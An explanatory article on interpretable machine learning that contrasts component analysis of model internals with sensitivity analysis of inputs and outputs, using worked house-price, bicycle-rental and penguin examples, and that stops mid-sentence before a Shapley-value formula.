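# Component Analysis and Sensitivity Analysis in Interpretable Machine Learning

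## The two families and where the distinction comes from

Interpretable machine learning develops methods for making predictive models understandable to people. Researchers use these methods to find faults in a model, justify its predictions, and sometimes learn about the subject it models. Many of the methods belong to one of two families. Component analysis assigns meaning to the numbers and structures inside a trained model. Sensitivity analysis changes the model's inputs and records how the predictions change, without examining its internals. The division comes from *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a short survey in which Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) sorted the existing methods by what they analyse.

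### A trained model as a function

Machine learning produces a program from examples instead of having a person write the rules. In supervised learning, the setting relevant here, each example pairs known facts with the right answer. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a house with 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms, an age of 15 years and a price of $345,000. The first three values are features, or input variables, and the price is the label, the quantity to predict.

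A model is a function that takes the features of a case and returns a prediction. The prediction also depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers that stay the same from one case to the next. The model can be written as ŷ = f(x; θ), where x denotes the features, θ the parameters and ŷ the prediction. The model's structure is the way f combines features and parameters, such as a weighted sum or a tree of yes-or-no conditions.

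Training is the search for good parameters, and in some kinds of model for a good structure as well. It needs a measure of error, the loss, which grows as a prediction moves away from the label. A common choice squares the difference, so that one error of 3 weighs as much as nine errors of 1. Many training procedures look for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

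θ̂ = the θ that minimises (1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here L is the loss, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the features and the label of example i. *Position Paper* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) points out that this average is only a proxy for what users care about, the expected loss on new cases. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and measure the loss on those.

Consider a small invented model that predicts house prices in thousands of euros:

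price = 2 × area + 60 × garden + 0.5 × area × garden

Area is the floor area in square metres, and garden is 1 if the house has a garden and 0 if it doesn't. The parameters are 2, 60 and 0.5. The model predicts 200, or €200,000, for a house of 100 square metres without a garden. If the house sells for €210,000, the squared loss is 10², or 100. The last term multiplies the two features, which creates an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature on the price depends on the value of the other.

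Component analysis would examine the three parameters and how the formula combines them to work out what each parameter means for a house. Without examining the formula, sensitivity analysis would compare the prices it gives for the same house with different floor areas, or with and without a garden. In terms of f(x; θ), component analysis studies θ and the form of f, while sensitivity analysis holds both fixed and varies x.

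Either approach is easy with three parameters. A deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of simple units, can have millions of parameters or more, and nobody can follow a prediction through all of them. People call such a model a black box, but the term covers two situations. A company may keep the parameters secret while letting customers send inputs and receive predictions. Or the parameters may be open to anyone, but the model is too complex for a human mind to understand; Scholbeck and colleagues use the term for these models too. Component analysis is impossible without access to the parameters, and harder when the model is complex. Sensitivity analysis is possible in both cases, as long as the analyst can submit inputs and see the predictions.

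### The division of 2020

Molnar and colleagues say that component analysis requires a model that breaks down into parts a person can interpret one at a time, even if no one understands the model as a whole. A linear regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of the features, meets this condition because each weight is the effect of its feature on the prediction. A decision tree meets it because a reader can trace the conditions that lead to a given prediction, such as "if the area exceeds 120 and there is a garden, predict 400".

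The condition is a matter of degree. A regression with hundreds of features and many interactions, or a very deep tree, still has separate parts, but too many for anyone to take in. But Molnar and colleagues count some analyses of complicated models as component analysis, such as searching for the images that most strongly activate one part of an image-recognition network. They concede that this blurs the line between an interpretable model and a black box.

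Because component analysis relies on the structure of a model, it is always specific to one kind of model. Molnar and colleagues consider this a practical drawback because developers often train several kinds of model on the same data and keep the most accurate one. A method for interpreting regression weights is of no use if that model is a neural network.

According to Molnar and colleagues, sensitivity methods manipulate the input data and analyse the resulting predictions. They often treat the model as a closed system that takes in feature values and returns a prediction. Some of these methods are local, meaning they explain a single prediction. For example, a counterfactual explanation might identify a small change to a house that would raise its predicted price above a chosen amount. Others are global and describe the model's average behaviour over a dataset, either by ranking features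 by importance or by plotting how the prediction changes with a feature. Molnar and colleagues call sensitivity methods "mostly" model-agnostic, meaning usable on any model. Their main exception is the saliency map, a picture that marks the pixels whose change would most affect an image classifier's output, because many versions are computed from values inside the network.

The survey's remaining group is surrogate models, which are simple models that imitate a complex one and that people interpret in its place. Molnar and colleagues describe this group as a mixture of the other two.

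Component analysis is defined by what is examined, while sensitivity analysis is defined by what the analyst does. Saliency maps are therefore hard to classify, because they use the model's internals to show the effect of changing the inputs. This mismatch between the definitions may also be one reason why other classifications have remained more common. Molnar and colleagues mention two in a footnote, which sort methods by whether interpretability enters before or after training and by whether a method works on any model. Molnar's later textbook bases its main scheme on these two in the chapter *Methods Overview*.

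### From regression to model-agnostic methods

Component analysis is much older than sensitivity analysis. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805, and Carl Friedrich Gauss published his own account in 1809. Both were interested in the orbits of comets and planets, and there is a long-running dispute over who had the method first. Stigler (1981), in *Gauss and the Invention of Least Squares*, concludes, without claiming proof, that Gauss probably had it well before Legendre but failed to communicate it to his contemporaries. Least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error, which is the squared loss described above. Regression grew into a large family of statistical models, and statisticians usually kept the form of the model simple on purpose. The *Introduction* to Molnar's textbook gives the example of alcohol and heart disease, where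 a researcher fits the model to get a coefficient that can be read as the effect of drinking on risk.

Rule-based learning followed in the mid-twentieth century. Loh (2014), in *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees*, identifies the first published regression-tree algorithm as Automatic Interaction Detection, which Morgan and Sonquist described in 1963. The algorithm starts with all the data in one group. It tries every way of splitting the group in two on a single feature, such as floor area above or below some value, and keeps the split that minimizes the total squared deviation of the labels from their group averages. It then repeats this step within each new group until further splits reduce the deviation too little. The prediction for a new case is the average label of the group it falls into.

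Statisticians began to question what the components of a tree mean soon after the first trees appeared, even though trees look easy to read. Loh cites a 1973 warning by Doyle that when two features are highly correlated, at most one of them may appear in the tree. A reader could then conclude that the missing feature does not matter, when the other has merely taken its place.

Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, combined many trees, each of which depends on its own random draw, and took a vote among them to make the prediction. This improved accuracy but made the model harder to read, since a person can read one tree but not several hundred. To partly make up for this, Breiman offered measures of each variable's importance. One of them shuffles a feature's values among the cases and records how much the prediction error changes. This is sensitivity analysis, since it needs only altered inputs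 and the predictions for them. Molnar and colleagues trace a second measure, the Gini importance, to the same paper. It is computed from the structure of the trees, which makes it component analysis. Both families were therefore present in a single algorithm almost two decades before anyone presented them together under these names.

Neural networks and other flexible models had been developing since the 1960s, mainly for prediction. They drew far more attention after a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, and demand for explanations followed. Molnar and colleagues say interpretable machine learning took off around 2015, based on Google searches and published papers. This is a rough measure because it tracks the popularity of two phrases, "Interpretable Machine Learning" and "Explainable AI", and would miss older work under other names. Many model-agnostic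 methods appeared in the following years. They are appealing because a developer can replace one model with another and keep the same method of explanation. By 2020, several were available as free software for R and Python.

### What the two names do not mean

Component analysis studies parts of a trained model, such as the coefficient 60 in the house-price formula. It is unrelated to principal component analysis, a much better-known statistical technique whose components are directions in the data. Principal component analysis requires only a table of data, without a label or predictive model. It replaces the original variables with new ones, each a weighted sum of the old, chosen so that the first captures as much of the variation in the data as possible and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. Applied to houses, it might merge floor area, number of rooms and number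 of bathrooms into one variable that amounts to "size".

The name "sensitivity analysis" is more troublesome because it has two other established uses. The older is as the name of a field that studies how uncertainty in the output of a mathematical model or system arises from uncertainty in its inputs. Scholbeck and colleagues trace the field's roots to the design of experiments and its emergence to the 1970s and 1980s, when computing power became available. Environmental scientists, engineers and economists use sensitivity analysis, and the European Union requires it in policy assessment.

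An "input" in that field can be anything that might vary, including a parameter. An analyst might suppose that the true garden premium lies between 50 and 70 rather than exactly at 60, and ask how much of the uncertainty in the price comes from that. Sensitivity analysis of a machine-learning model, in the sense of Molnar and colleagues, keeps the trained parameters fixed and changes only the features. That field also often deals with models built from known physical processes, which an analyst can reasonably query across the whole range of inputs. In machine learning, however, the features usually depend on one another, and many combinations, such as a house of 300 square metres with a single room, hardly occur in the training data.

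Molnar and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing model sensitivity with the research field of sensitivity analysis, though they acknowledge that the two share some methods. Two of those colleagues, Casalicchio and Bischl, co-wrote the *Position Paper* three years later with Scholbeck and others. The *Position Paper* argues that interpretable machine learning as a whole is a form of sensitivity analysis. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that the idea of splitting a function into simpler terms goes back to Hoeffding in 1948 and underlies much of the older field, and that machine-learning researchers later redeveloped it without giving full credit. They also draw on regression coefficients and tree splits. They argue that a coefficient is already a sensitivity, because it gives exactly how much the prediction changes when a feature changes.

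The historical complaint seems fair, and the point about coefficients is correct but limited. If methods are classified by the question they are used to answer, much of component analysis does become sensitivity analysis. But Scholbeck and colleagues also note that model-specific interpretations don't require querying the model. The 2020 distinction therefore still holds between reading a result directly from the model and running the model on changed inputs to compare the outputs.

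The narrower use comes from deep learning, where "sensitivity analysis" often means one particular kind of heatmap. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* contains the term "sensitivity heatmaps" as early as 2015.

 The authors of *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) computed these heatmaps from partial derivatives, which measure how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would affect the network's output. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define the score of pixel i as the size of the derivative:

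Rᵢ = ‖∂f(x)/∂xᵢ‖

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a version of sensitivity analysis that scores each input feature by its squared partial derivative. The scores add up to the squared length of the gradient (the list of all the partial derivatives), so they divide up the output's local variation rather than the output itself. For a network that detects cars, they show what would make the image more or less of a car rather than what makes it a car. Samek and colleagues give the example of a photograph in which yellow flowers hide part of a rooster. The flowers can score highly because changing those pixels could uncover more of the bird, even though flowers are no evidence of a rooster.

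Samek and colleagues also report that sensitivity analysis does worse than layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. This result applies only to gradient heatmaps, not to the whole sensitivity analysis family. They tested both methods on 5,040 images by replacing small patches of each image with random values, starting with the patches the heatmap rated highest, and measuring how fast the prediction score fell. The score fell faster with the heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation. This test is itself a sensitivity analysis in the broader sense used by Molnar and colleagues.

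## Component analysis of models built to be readable

Component analysis is easiest on models designed to be readable, such as regressions, trees and rule lists. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Component analysis requires decomposability but not simulatability, the stricter condition that a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every step from the inputs to the prediction in a reasonable time. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as decomposable, but not the reverse. For example, a regression with hundreds of features is decomposable but too large to be simulatable.

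The condition applies to the inputs as well as the parameters. If the house-price model used an anonymous "feature 17" instead of floor area, its coefficient would be just as easy to find but would mean nothing to a buyer.

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that tested simulatability and decomposability separately. For simulatability, people picked the output of a formula from several options. For decomposability, they answered questions about how the formula behaves when one variable changes within an interval. These are sensitivity questions, but people had to answer them by reading the formula, without running it. Much of the skill in reading a component is answering such questions correctly.

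### Coefficients

A linear regression without interactions predicts β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ. The coefficient βⱼ is the change in the prediction when feature xⱼ rises by one unit and every other feature stays the same.

With an interaction, this reading fails. In the house-price model,

price = 2 × area + 60 × garden + 0.5 × area × garden

a garden adds 60 + 0.5 × area. The coefficient 60 is therefore the value of a garden for a house of zero area, which nobody sells. A garden adds 85 (thousand euros) at 50 square metres, 110 at 100 and 160 at 200. Similarly, the coefficient 2 is the price of a square metre only in a house without a garden. With a garden, a square metre costs 2.5.

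The number 60 also depends on how someone chose to write the formula. If area is counted from 100 square metres instead of from zero, the same model becomes

price = 200 + 2 × (area − 100) + 110 × garden + 0.5 × (area − 100) × garden

Every house gets the same price as before, but the garden's coefficient is now 110. Sensitivity analysis gives the same results for both versions because it compares only predictions. Component analysis gives a different number for each version, and both are correct as long as the reader knows the rest of the formula.

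*GLM, GAM and more*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook, gives a real example with the same structure, a regression that predicts daily bicycle rentals. Its coefficient for temperature is 74.5, and its coefficient for the product of temperature and working day is −34.4. The effect of temperature on a working day is the sum of the two, so each additional degree adds 74.5 predicted rentals on a day off and 40.1 on a working day. The negative coefficient means that warmth increases rentals less on working days, not that it reduces them. The coefficient for a working day, 776.7, is the predicted difference between a working day and an otherwise identical day off at zero degrees. This difference shrinks by 34.4 with each degree, so above roughly 23 degrees the model predicts fewer rentals on the working day.

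Logistic regression predicts the probability p of one of two outcomes, and here the coefficients need translating. The weighted sum equals the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are p / (1 − p):

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

Raising xⱼ by one unit adds βⱼ to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by exp(βⱼ), the odds ratio.

The chapter *Logistic Regression* in the same textbook fits such a model to predict whether a chinstrap penguin is female. The coefficient for bill length in millimetres is −0.53, so each extra millimetre multiplies the odds by exp(−0.53), or about 0.59, if everything else is equal. A penguin with an 80% probability of being female has odds of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. With a bill one millimetre longer, its odds would be about 2.35, which is a probability of 70%. The same difference in bill length lowers a probability of 50% to 37%, but one of 98% only to 97%. The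 change in probability therefore varies even though the odds ratio is constant, and most people want to know the probability. In *Simple Ways to Interpret Effects in Modeling Binary Data*, Agresti, Tarantola and Varriale report from their consulting and teaching that people outside statistics can find odds ratios hard to interpret.

The intercept of the penguin model is 95.86, which corresponds to odds of about 4 × 10⁴¹. It applies to a light penguin whose bill and flippers have zero length. The intercept is uninformative because no such penguin exists.

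### Units and related features

The largest coefficient in a linear model doesn't necessarily belong to the most important feature, because some features vary more than others. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* shows this with a model of the wages of 534 people in a 1985 survey. Not belonging to a union has a coefficient of −0.117, compared with 0.055 for a year of education and 0.035 for a year of experience. But union membership can only change by one, while experience ranges over decades. scikit-learn therefore multiplies each coefficient by the standard deviation of its feature, a measure of how much the feature typically varies. The result is about 0.43 for experience and 0.14 for education, but no more than about 0.06 in absolute value for union membership.

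The page also mislabels the coefficients, which shows how easy they are to misread. It gives them in dollars per hour, but the model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage. A coefficient of 0.055 for education means that each additional year of education multiplies the predicted wage by about 1.13.

Age has a negative coefficient in this model, even though older people in the data tend to earn more. The coefficient describes how the prediction changes with age when everything else is equal. In the five sample rows printed on the page, experience always equals age minus years of education minus six. If that holds generally, nobody can become a year older while education and experience both stay the same, so the coefficient describes a change that cannot happen. It is also unstable, because when scikit-learn refits the model on different parts of the data, the coefficient of age is sometimes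 negative and that of experience positive, and sometimes the reverse. Without age in the model, the coefficient of experience varies much less.

Lipton gives a medical example of the same fragility. The association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system. So a coefficient can be an exact description of the model and still change sign when someone adds a column to the data.

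### Trees, rule lists and point scores

A decision tree divides all possible cases into regions, called leaves, and predicts a constant in each. As a formula,

f(x) = Σ cₘ × 1[x is in leaf m]

where cₘ is the prediction of leaf m and the bracket is 1 for the leaf that contains x and 0 for all the others.

The textbook's chapter *Decision trees* fits a small tree to the bicycle data using two features, the temperature and the number of days since data collection began. The tree predicts about 1,800 rentals up to day 105 and about 3,900 from then until day 430. After day 430, it predicts about 4,600 below 12 degrees and about 6,600 above. For day 500 at 15 degrees, the path from the top of the tree to the leaf is "later than day 430, warmer than 12 degrees", so the prediction is 6,600.

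Comparing paths through the tree reveals an interaction that following one path would not. Temperature makes a difference of 2,000 predicted rentals after day 430 and none before it, although no single parameter represents this interaction. The tree is also visibly crude, since after day 430 warming from 11 to 13 degrees adds 2,000 rentals and warming from 13 to 30 adds none.

A rule list is a chain of if-then-else statements. A rule list for houses might be "if the area exceeds 120 and there is a garden, predict 400; otherwise, if the area exceeds 120, predict 300; otherwise, predict 180." The first rule that fits makes the prediction, so the middle rule covers only large houses without a garden, even though it doesn't mention gardens. To interpret the fortieth rule in a long list, a reader has to know that none of the first thirty-nine applied. One way to make this easier, described in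 *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), is to require that the predicted probabilities fall from each rule to the next. In a hospital, the rules for the most urgent patients would then come first, so identifying those patients would take the fewest questions.

Scoring systems are linear models with a few small whole-number coefficients, and they come closest to full simulatability. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for sleep apnea. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, 2 more for an index of at least 40, and −6 for being female. A patient with a total above 1 screens positive. A 65-year-old woman with hypertension and an index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4 and screens positive. Without hypertension she would score 0 and screen negative. A doctor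 can work out both scores at the bedside, which would be much harder with coefficients such as 53.2 and −61.8.

### Additive curves

A straight line is often too simple. Bicycle rentals rise with temperature up to a point and then fall when it gets too hot. A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each coefficient with a curve:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The choice of the function g depends on the type of outcome. For a quantity such as price, g can leave the sum as it is, and for a probability it is usually the log odds. A reader plots each curve fⱼ against its feature. Software usually centres the curves, so the height at any point is the difference from the average prediction. In a model of bicycle rentals that uses temperature alone, the curve is at about −3,000 at zero degrees, so the model predicts about 3,000 fewer rentals than average.

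The readable component here is the curve rather than the parameters behind it. One common method builds the curve from splines, which are simple fixed functions that the model weights and adds up. In the bicycle example of *GLM, GAM and more*, four spline weights (−922, −741, 2,333 and 611) produce the temperature curve, but none of them has a meaning in terms of degrees or bicycles. Component analysis therefore requires choosing which level of the model to interpret, and the smallest parts are not always the best choice.

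The older way to fit a GAM is backfitting, which repeatedly adjusts each curve to the error left by the others until the curves barely change. An Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, builds its curves from small decision trees. The algorithm starts by predicting the average for every case. It then fits a small tree to the current errors using a single feature, such as floor area. Suppose the tree splits the houses at 120 square metres, and the predictions are 40 too low above that size and 20 too high for the rest. The algorithm adds a small fraction of this correction, say a twentieth, to the area curve, which raises it by 2 above 120 and lowers it by 1 below. It recomputes the errors, moves on to the next feature, and cycles through all the features many times. Taking small steps in turn keeps the first feature from absorbing an effect that it shares with a later one.

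Each tree splits on a single feature, so all the trees for floor area add up to one function of floor area, which looks like a staircase when plotted. Thousands of trees can therefore be shown as one plot per feature. Ordinary boosted trees can't be reduced this way because each tree mixes several features. The steps let the curve follow abrupt changes in the data that a smooth spline would blur. An EBM also averages over trees fitted to different random samples, which makes the curves more stable.

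### Adding interactions without losing the curves

A GAM has no interactions, so it could not reproduce the house-price model. The GA2M extends the GAM with a few two-feature functions, which people read as heatmaps. An EBM can also include these functions, with the pairs of features usually chosen by FAST, a quick greedy search.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) examines how these pairs make a model harder to read. In a GA2M of hourly bicycle rentals, the effect of the hour is spread over one curve and seven heatmaps. The hour no longer has its own contribution to a prediction, because each heatmap belongs to two features jointly. A change in the hour also has no single effect. Going from 8 to 10 a.m. on a working day lowers the prediction by 257 to 430 rentals in the middle 90% of cases.

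The alternative it proposes, the Conditionally Additive Local Model (CALM), gives a feature several curves and a simple condition for choosing among them. The hour, for example, has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 in the morning, the working-day curve is at +246 and the day-off curve is at −122. Going from 8 to 10 lowers the prediction by 353 on every working day and raises it by 134 on every day off. The algorithm finds the conditions through sensitivity analysis of another model. It trains a black box and changes its inputs to find regions where a feature has nearly the same effect on every case. It then fits CALM's curves to the data.

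The hour's curve does not show the hour's full effect, however, because the hour also determines which temperature curve applies, with a switch between 6 and 7 in the morning. Crossing that point changes the prediction by 36 to 334 rentals more than the hour's own curve shows, and a dotted line on the plot marks the jump. The +246 for the hour excludes this indirect effect. CALM gives each feature a single contribution partly by assigning a shared effect to one of the features that share it, which is a convention rather than a finding about the data.

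In a user study, 25 people answered questions about how the prediction changes with the hour. They got 54% right with CALM's curves and 34% right with the GA2M's heatmaps. The study didn't balance the order in which people saw the two models, so practice may explain some of the difference. Even with CALM, nearly half the answers were wrong, although the questions concerned only one feature of a model designed to be readable and about half the participants rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning. CALM's curves also come with some loss of accuracy. It never did worse than a plain GAM on 24 datasets, but it did worse than an EBM with pairs on 11 of them.

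Another approach keeps the EBM and improves the choice of interactions. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) fit TabPFN, a large network pretrained on synthetic tables. They mask different combinations of features, use the resulting predictions to estimate which interactions matter, and pass the most frequent ones to an EBM. On 35 small regression datasets, the method's average rank among nine methods was 3.52 on absolute error, against 4.64 for FAST. On 44 classification datasets, the average ranks were 3.05 and 3.81 on the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Ranks don't show how large the gains were. The method can also select interactions among three features, which no single heatmap can display, so the more accurate model may be harder to read.

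### Keeping a model small enough to read

A model is harder to read when it has more terms, curved effects or interactions, because the reader has to combine them. With trees, depth matters most. Lipton notes that a tree's size can grow much faster than the work of making one prediction. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 leaves, but each prediction needs only ten answers. Someone could therefore check the decision on their own loan without knowing how the tree treats other applicants. Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently readable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

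The usual remedy is to make complexity costly during training. Rudin and colleagues write the general form as

average loss + C × penalty for complexity

where a larger C gives a simpler model. In the LASSO, a method for linear models, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features on a common scale, this moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount and sets the small ones to exactly zero. With an amount of 0.5, the coefficients 3, −1.2 and 0.4 become 2.5, −0.7 and 0. The reader has one term fewer to deal with, but the two that remain are now too small to be read as full effects. Rudin and colleagues warn that this bias becomes strong when only a few terms survive. Units matter again as well, because a feature in small units has a small coefficient and largely escapes the penalty. Analysts therefore put features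 on a common scale first.

For trees, the traditional remedy is pruning, which grows a large tree and then cuts back branches that contribute little. Pruning can't repair a poor split near the top, since the standard algorithms choose one split at a time and never go back. Newer algorithms search for the best tree as a whole, with a penalty for each leaf. On Monk 2, a classic test problem, the standard algorithm CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that was 69% accurate on new cases, while the optimal-tree algorithm GOSDT produced one with 9 leaves that was 73% accurate. The 16-leaf tree would have made the problem look more complicated than it is. However, searching for the best tree is slow. In 2021 the best methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes, and the time often grew exponentially with the number of features. *Interpretable ML Under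 the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of ordinary trees and tests GOSDT alongside them in its comparison of readable models.

Monotonicity constraints simplify a model without removing anything from it. They force the prediction to move in only one direction as a feature rises, so that, for example, a larger floor area never lowers the predicted price. In a staircase curve, this only requires forbidding downward steps. The reader then knows the direction of the effect everywhere and has no small dips to explain. The constraint helps only if the direction is known beforehand, because it would also hide a real reversal, such as the fall in bicycle rentals on very hot days.

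Rudin and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that people resist very simple accounts of things they know to be complex, so a smaller model is not always easier to accept. For loan decisions, they suggest using several small models, such as one for length of credit and another for past defaults, with a larger model that combines their results. A loan officer could then examine each small model separately, which is a form of decomposability where the components are whole models.

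## Sensitivity analysis by changing a model's inputs

Sensitivity analysis requires running the trained model on altered inputs, whereas a reader can look up a coefficient as soon as training is over. In *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation*, Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues (2019) showed that many sensitivity analysis methods follow the same four steps, despite their different names and notations. The analyst samples some cases from the data, mainly to save computing time, and then intervenes by replacing some of their feature values. The model predicts for the altered cases, and the analyst aggregates the predictions into a curve or a score. The predictions often describe single cases, and aggregating them gives a global explanation.

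The house-price model can serve as the example again:

price = 2 × area + 60 × garden + 0.5 × area × garden

Suppose the houses in a town are either 60 or 140 square metres, with or without a garden, and all four kinds are equally common. Without a garden, the model predicts 120,000 euros for the small house and 280,000 for the large one. With a garden, it predicts 210,000 and 410,000. The average prediction is 255,000 euros.

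### Effect curves

An individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve, follows one case while a single feature changes. The analyst picks a house, replaces its floor area with a series of other values, leaves its other features alone and plots the predictions:

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, rᵢ)

Here v is the inserted value and rᵢ stands for the remaining features of case i. The curve is the line 2v for a house without a garden and 60 + 2.5v for a house with one.

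Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced ICE curves to show what an older plot can hide. That plot is partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, and it is the average of the ICE curves:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, rᵢ)

Half the houses in the town have gardens, so the partial dependence on area is 30 + 2.25v. The slope of 2.25 means that if every house grew by one square metre, the average predicted price would rise by €2,250. No house's predicted price would rise by exactly that amount, because an extra square metre adds €2,000 without a garden and €2,500 with one.

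Here the average is close to both of the underlying slopes, but Goldstein and colleagues constructed an example where it is far from both. They simulated 1,000 observations in which the outcome rises by 5 per unit of one feature when a second feature is positive, and falls by 5 per unit when the second feature is negative. They trained boosted trees on the data. The partial dependence curve for the first feature was almost flat, as if the feature did not matter, while the ICE curves rose or fell steeply.

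Goldstein and colleagues found a milder version in real data on Boston house values. A random forest's partial dependence on the age of the homes in a district was largely flat, with perhaps a slight decline. The ICE curves suggested that the predicted value rises with age in districts whose homes have more rooms than the median, and falls with age in the others. To make this visible, they shifted all the curves to start from the same point. Curves that differ only in height indicate that a feature has no interactions in the model, but these fanned out, which indicates that age has some.

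Partial dependence inserts every value into every case, which can create very unusual cases when features are correlated. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects, or ALE, which move each case only a short distance. The analyst divides the range of the feature into intervals. For each case in an interval, the model predicts once with the feature at the upper end of the interval and once with it at the lower end. The analyst averages the differences within each interval and adds up these averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest:

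ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) × Σᵢ [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)] − constant

The outer sum covers the intervals up to v, and the inner sum covers the nₖ cases in interval k, which runs from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ. The constant centres the curve at zero.

A second town has houses of every size from 60 to 140 square metres. A fifth of the houses below 100 square metres have gardens, and so do four fifths of those above. The two groups are equally large, so half of all houses have gardens. The partial dependence on area averages over all the houses, so its slope is still 2.25 everywhere. The ALE curve for the same model averages only over houses of about the given size, so its slope is 2.1 below 100 square metres and 2.4 above.

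ALE also takes less computation than partial dependence. For one feature, it needs two predictions per case, however many intervals there are, whereas partial dependence needs one for every point on the curve. Apley calculates that with 50 points, partial dependence takes 25 times as many predictions as ALE for one feature and 625 times as many for a pair.

### Importance scores

An importance score reduces a feature's role to one number, which makes it possible to rank features. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy the model loses when a feature stops being informative. The analyst takes a set of cases with known labels, shuffles one feature's values among them, and lets the model predict again. The score is the increase in the average loss:

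PFI = (1/n) × Σ L(f(ṽᵢ, rᵢ), yᵢ) − (1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ṽᵢ is the shuffled value that case i receives. Breiman's measure for random forests works this way. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended it to any model and divided the two losses instead of subtracting them. They call the result model reliance. A value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means that it makes no difference. Values below 1 are possible too, for instance if the model treats a feature as raising the outcome when it really lowers it.

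Suppose that for every kind of house in the first town, the model's predictions are 10 too high half the time and 10 too low the other half, so the average squared loss is 100. Shuffling the garden values gives half the houses the wrong value. This shifts the prediction by 90 for a small house and 130 for a large one, and raises the average loss by 6,250. Shuffling the areas raises the average loss by 16,400, so area is the more important feature by this measure.

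The choice between subtracting and dividing affects comparisons between models. The model reliance for gardens is 6,350 / 100, or 63.5. If the model used gardens in exactly the same way but its errors were 20 instead of 10, the difference would still be 6,250, while the ratio would fall to about 17.

Either version also depends on the houses in the sample. If every house had 140 square metres, shuffling the areas would change nothing, so the importance of area would be zero, even though the model would still add 2 or 2.5 for each extra square metre.

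Sobol indices come from the older field of sensitivity analysis and need no labels. They divide up the variance of the predictions. The method first splits the model into an average, one term for each feature and terms for the interactions. If the features are independent, as they are in the first town, there is only one way to do this:

price = 255 + 2.25 × (area − 100) + 110 × (garden − 0.5) + 0.5 × (area − 100) × (garden − 0.5)

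This is the same model as before, written so that each term averages out to zero. The Sobol index of feature j is the variance of its own term fⱼ as a share of the total:

Sⱼ = Var(fⱼ(xⱼ)) / Var(f(x))

The variances of the three terms are 8,100, 3,025 and 100, which add up to 11,225. Area therefore accounts for 72% of the variance, the garden for 27% and their interaction for 1%.

An analyst who cannot see the formula can estimate the index in the usual four steps: sample houses, set their area to a fixed value while the other features vary, collect the predictions, and average them. The analyst repeats this for many areas, and the variance of the resulting averages is the numerator of the fraction.

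A small share of variance can still matter to a buyer. The interaction accounts for only 1% of the variance, but it is why a garden adds 130 to a large house and 90 to a small one.

A feature's total Sobol index also includes every interaction the feature takes part in. It is 73% for area and 28% for the garden. The two add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction between area and garden.

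Some importance scores in machine learning are very close to Sobol indices. Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues describe one that is the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve, based on the idea that a feature with a flat curve is unimportant. For area, the standard deviation is 90, and its square is the 8,100 above. For categorical features, the standard deviation is estimated by dividing the range of the curve by four. This gives the garden a score of 27.5, although the standard deviation is 55. A yes-or-no feature that splits the data evenly therefore gets half the importance it should have compared with area.

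*Impact Range Assessment (IRA)* (Ellis, 2026) measures the range of a model's predictions as one feature moves across its observed values. In the town, moving area from 60 to 140 changes the price by 160 without a garden and by 200 with one. Ellis tested the measure on two benchmark datasets with five kinds of regression model and found that the ranking of the features depended on the model. Ellis presents it as a complement to permutation importance and similar scores.

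### Explaining a single prediction

Global scores do not explain why a particular house is expensive. The model values the house of 140 square metres with a garden at 410, and a house of 100 square metres without one at 200. The owner might want to know how much of the difference of 210 comes from the area and how much from the garden.

The answer depends on which feature changes first. If the area increases first, it adds 80, and the garden then adds 130. If the garden comes first, it adds 110, and the extra area then adds 100. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, average each feature's contribution over all possible orders. Area gets (80 + 100) / 2 = 90 and the garden gets (130 + 110) / 2 = 120, which add up to 210.

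The general formula for feature j is

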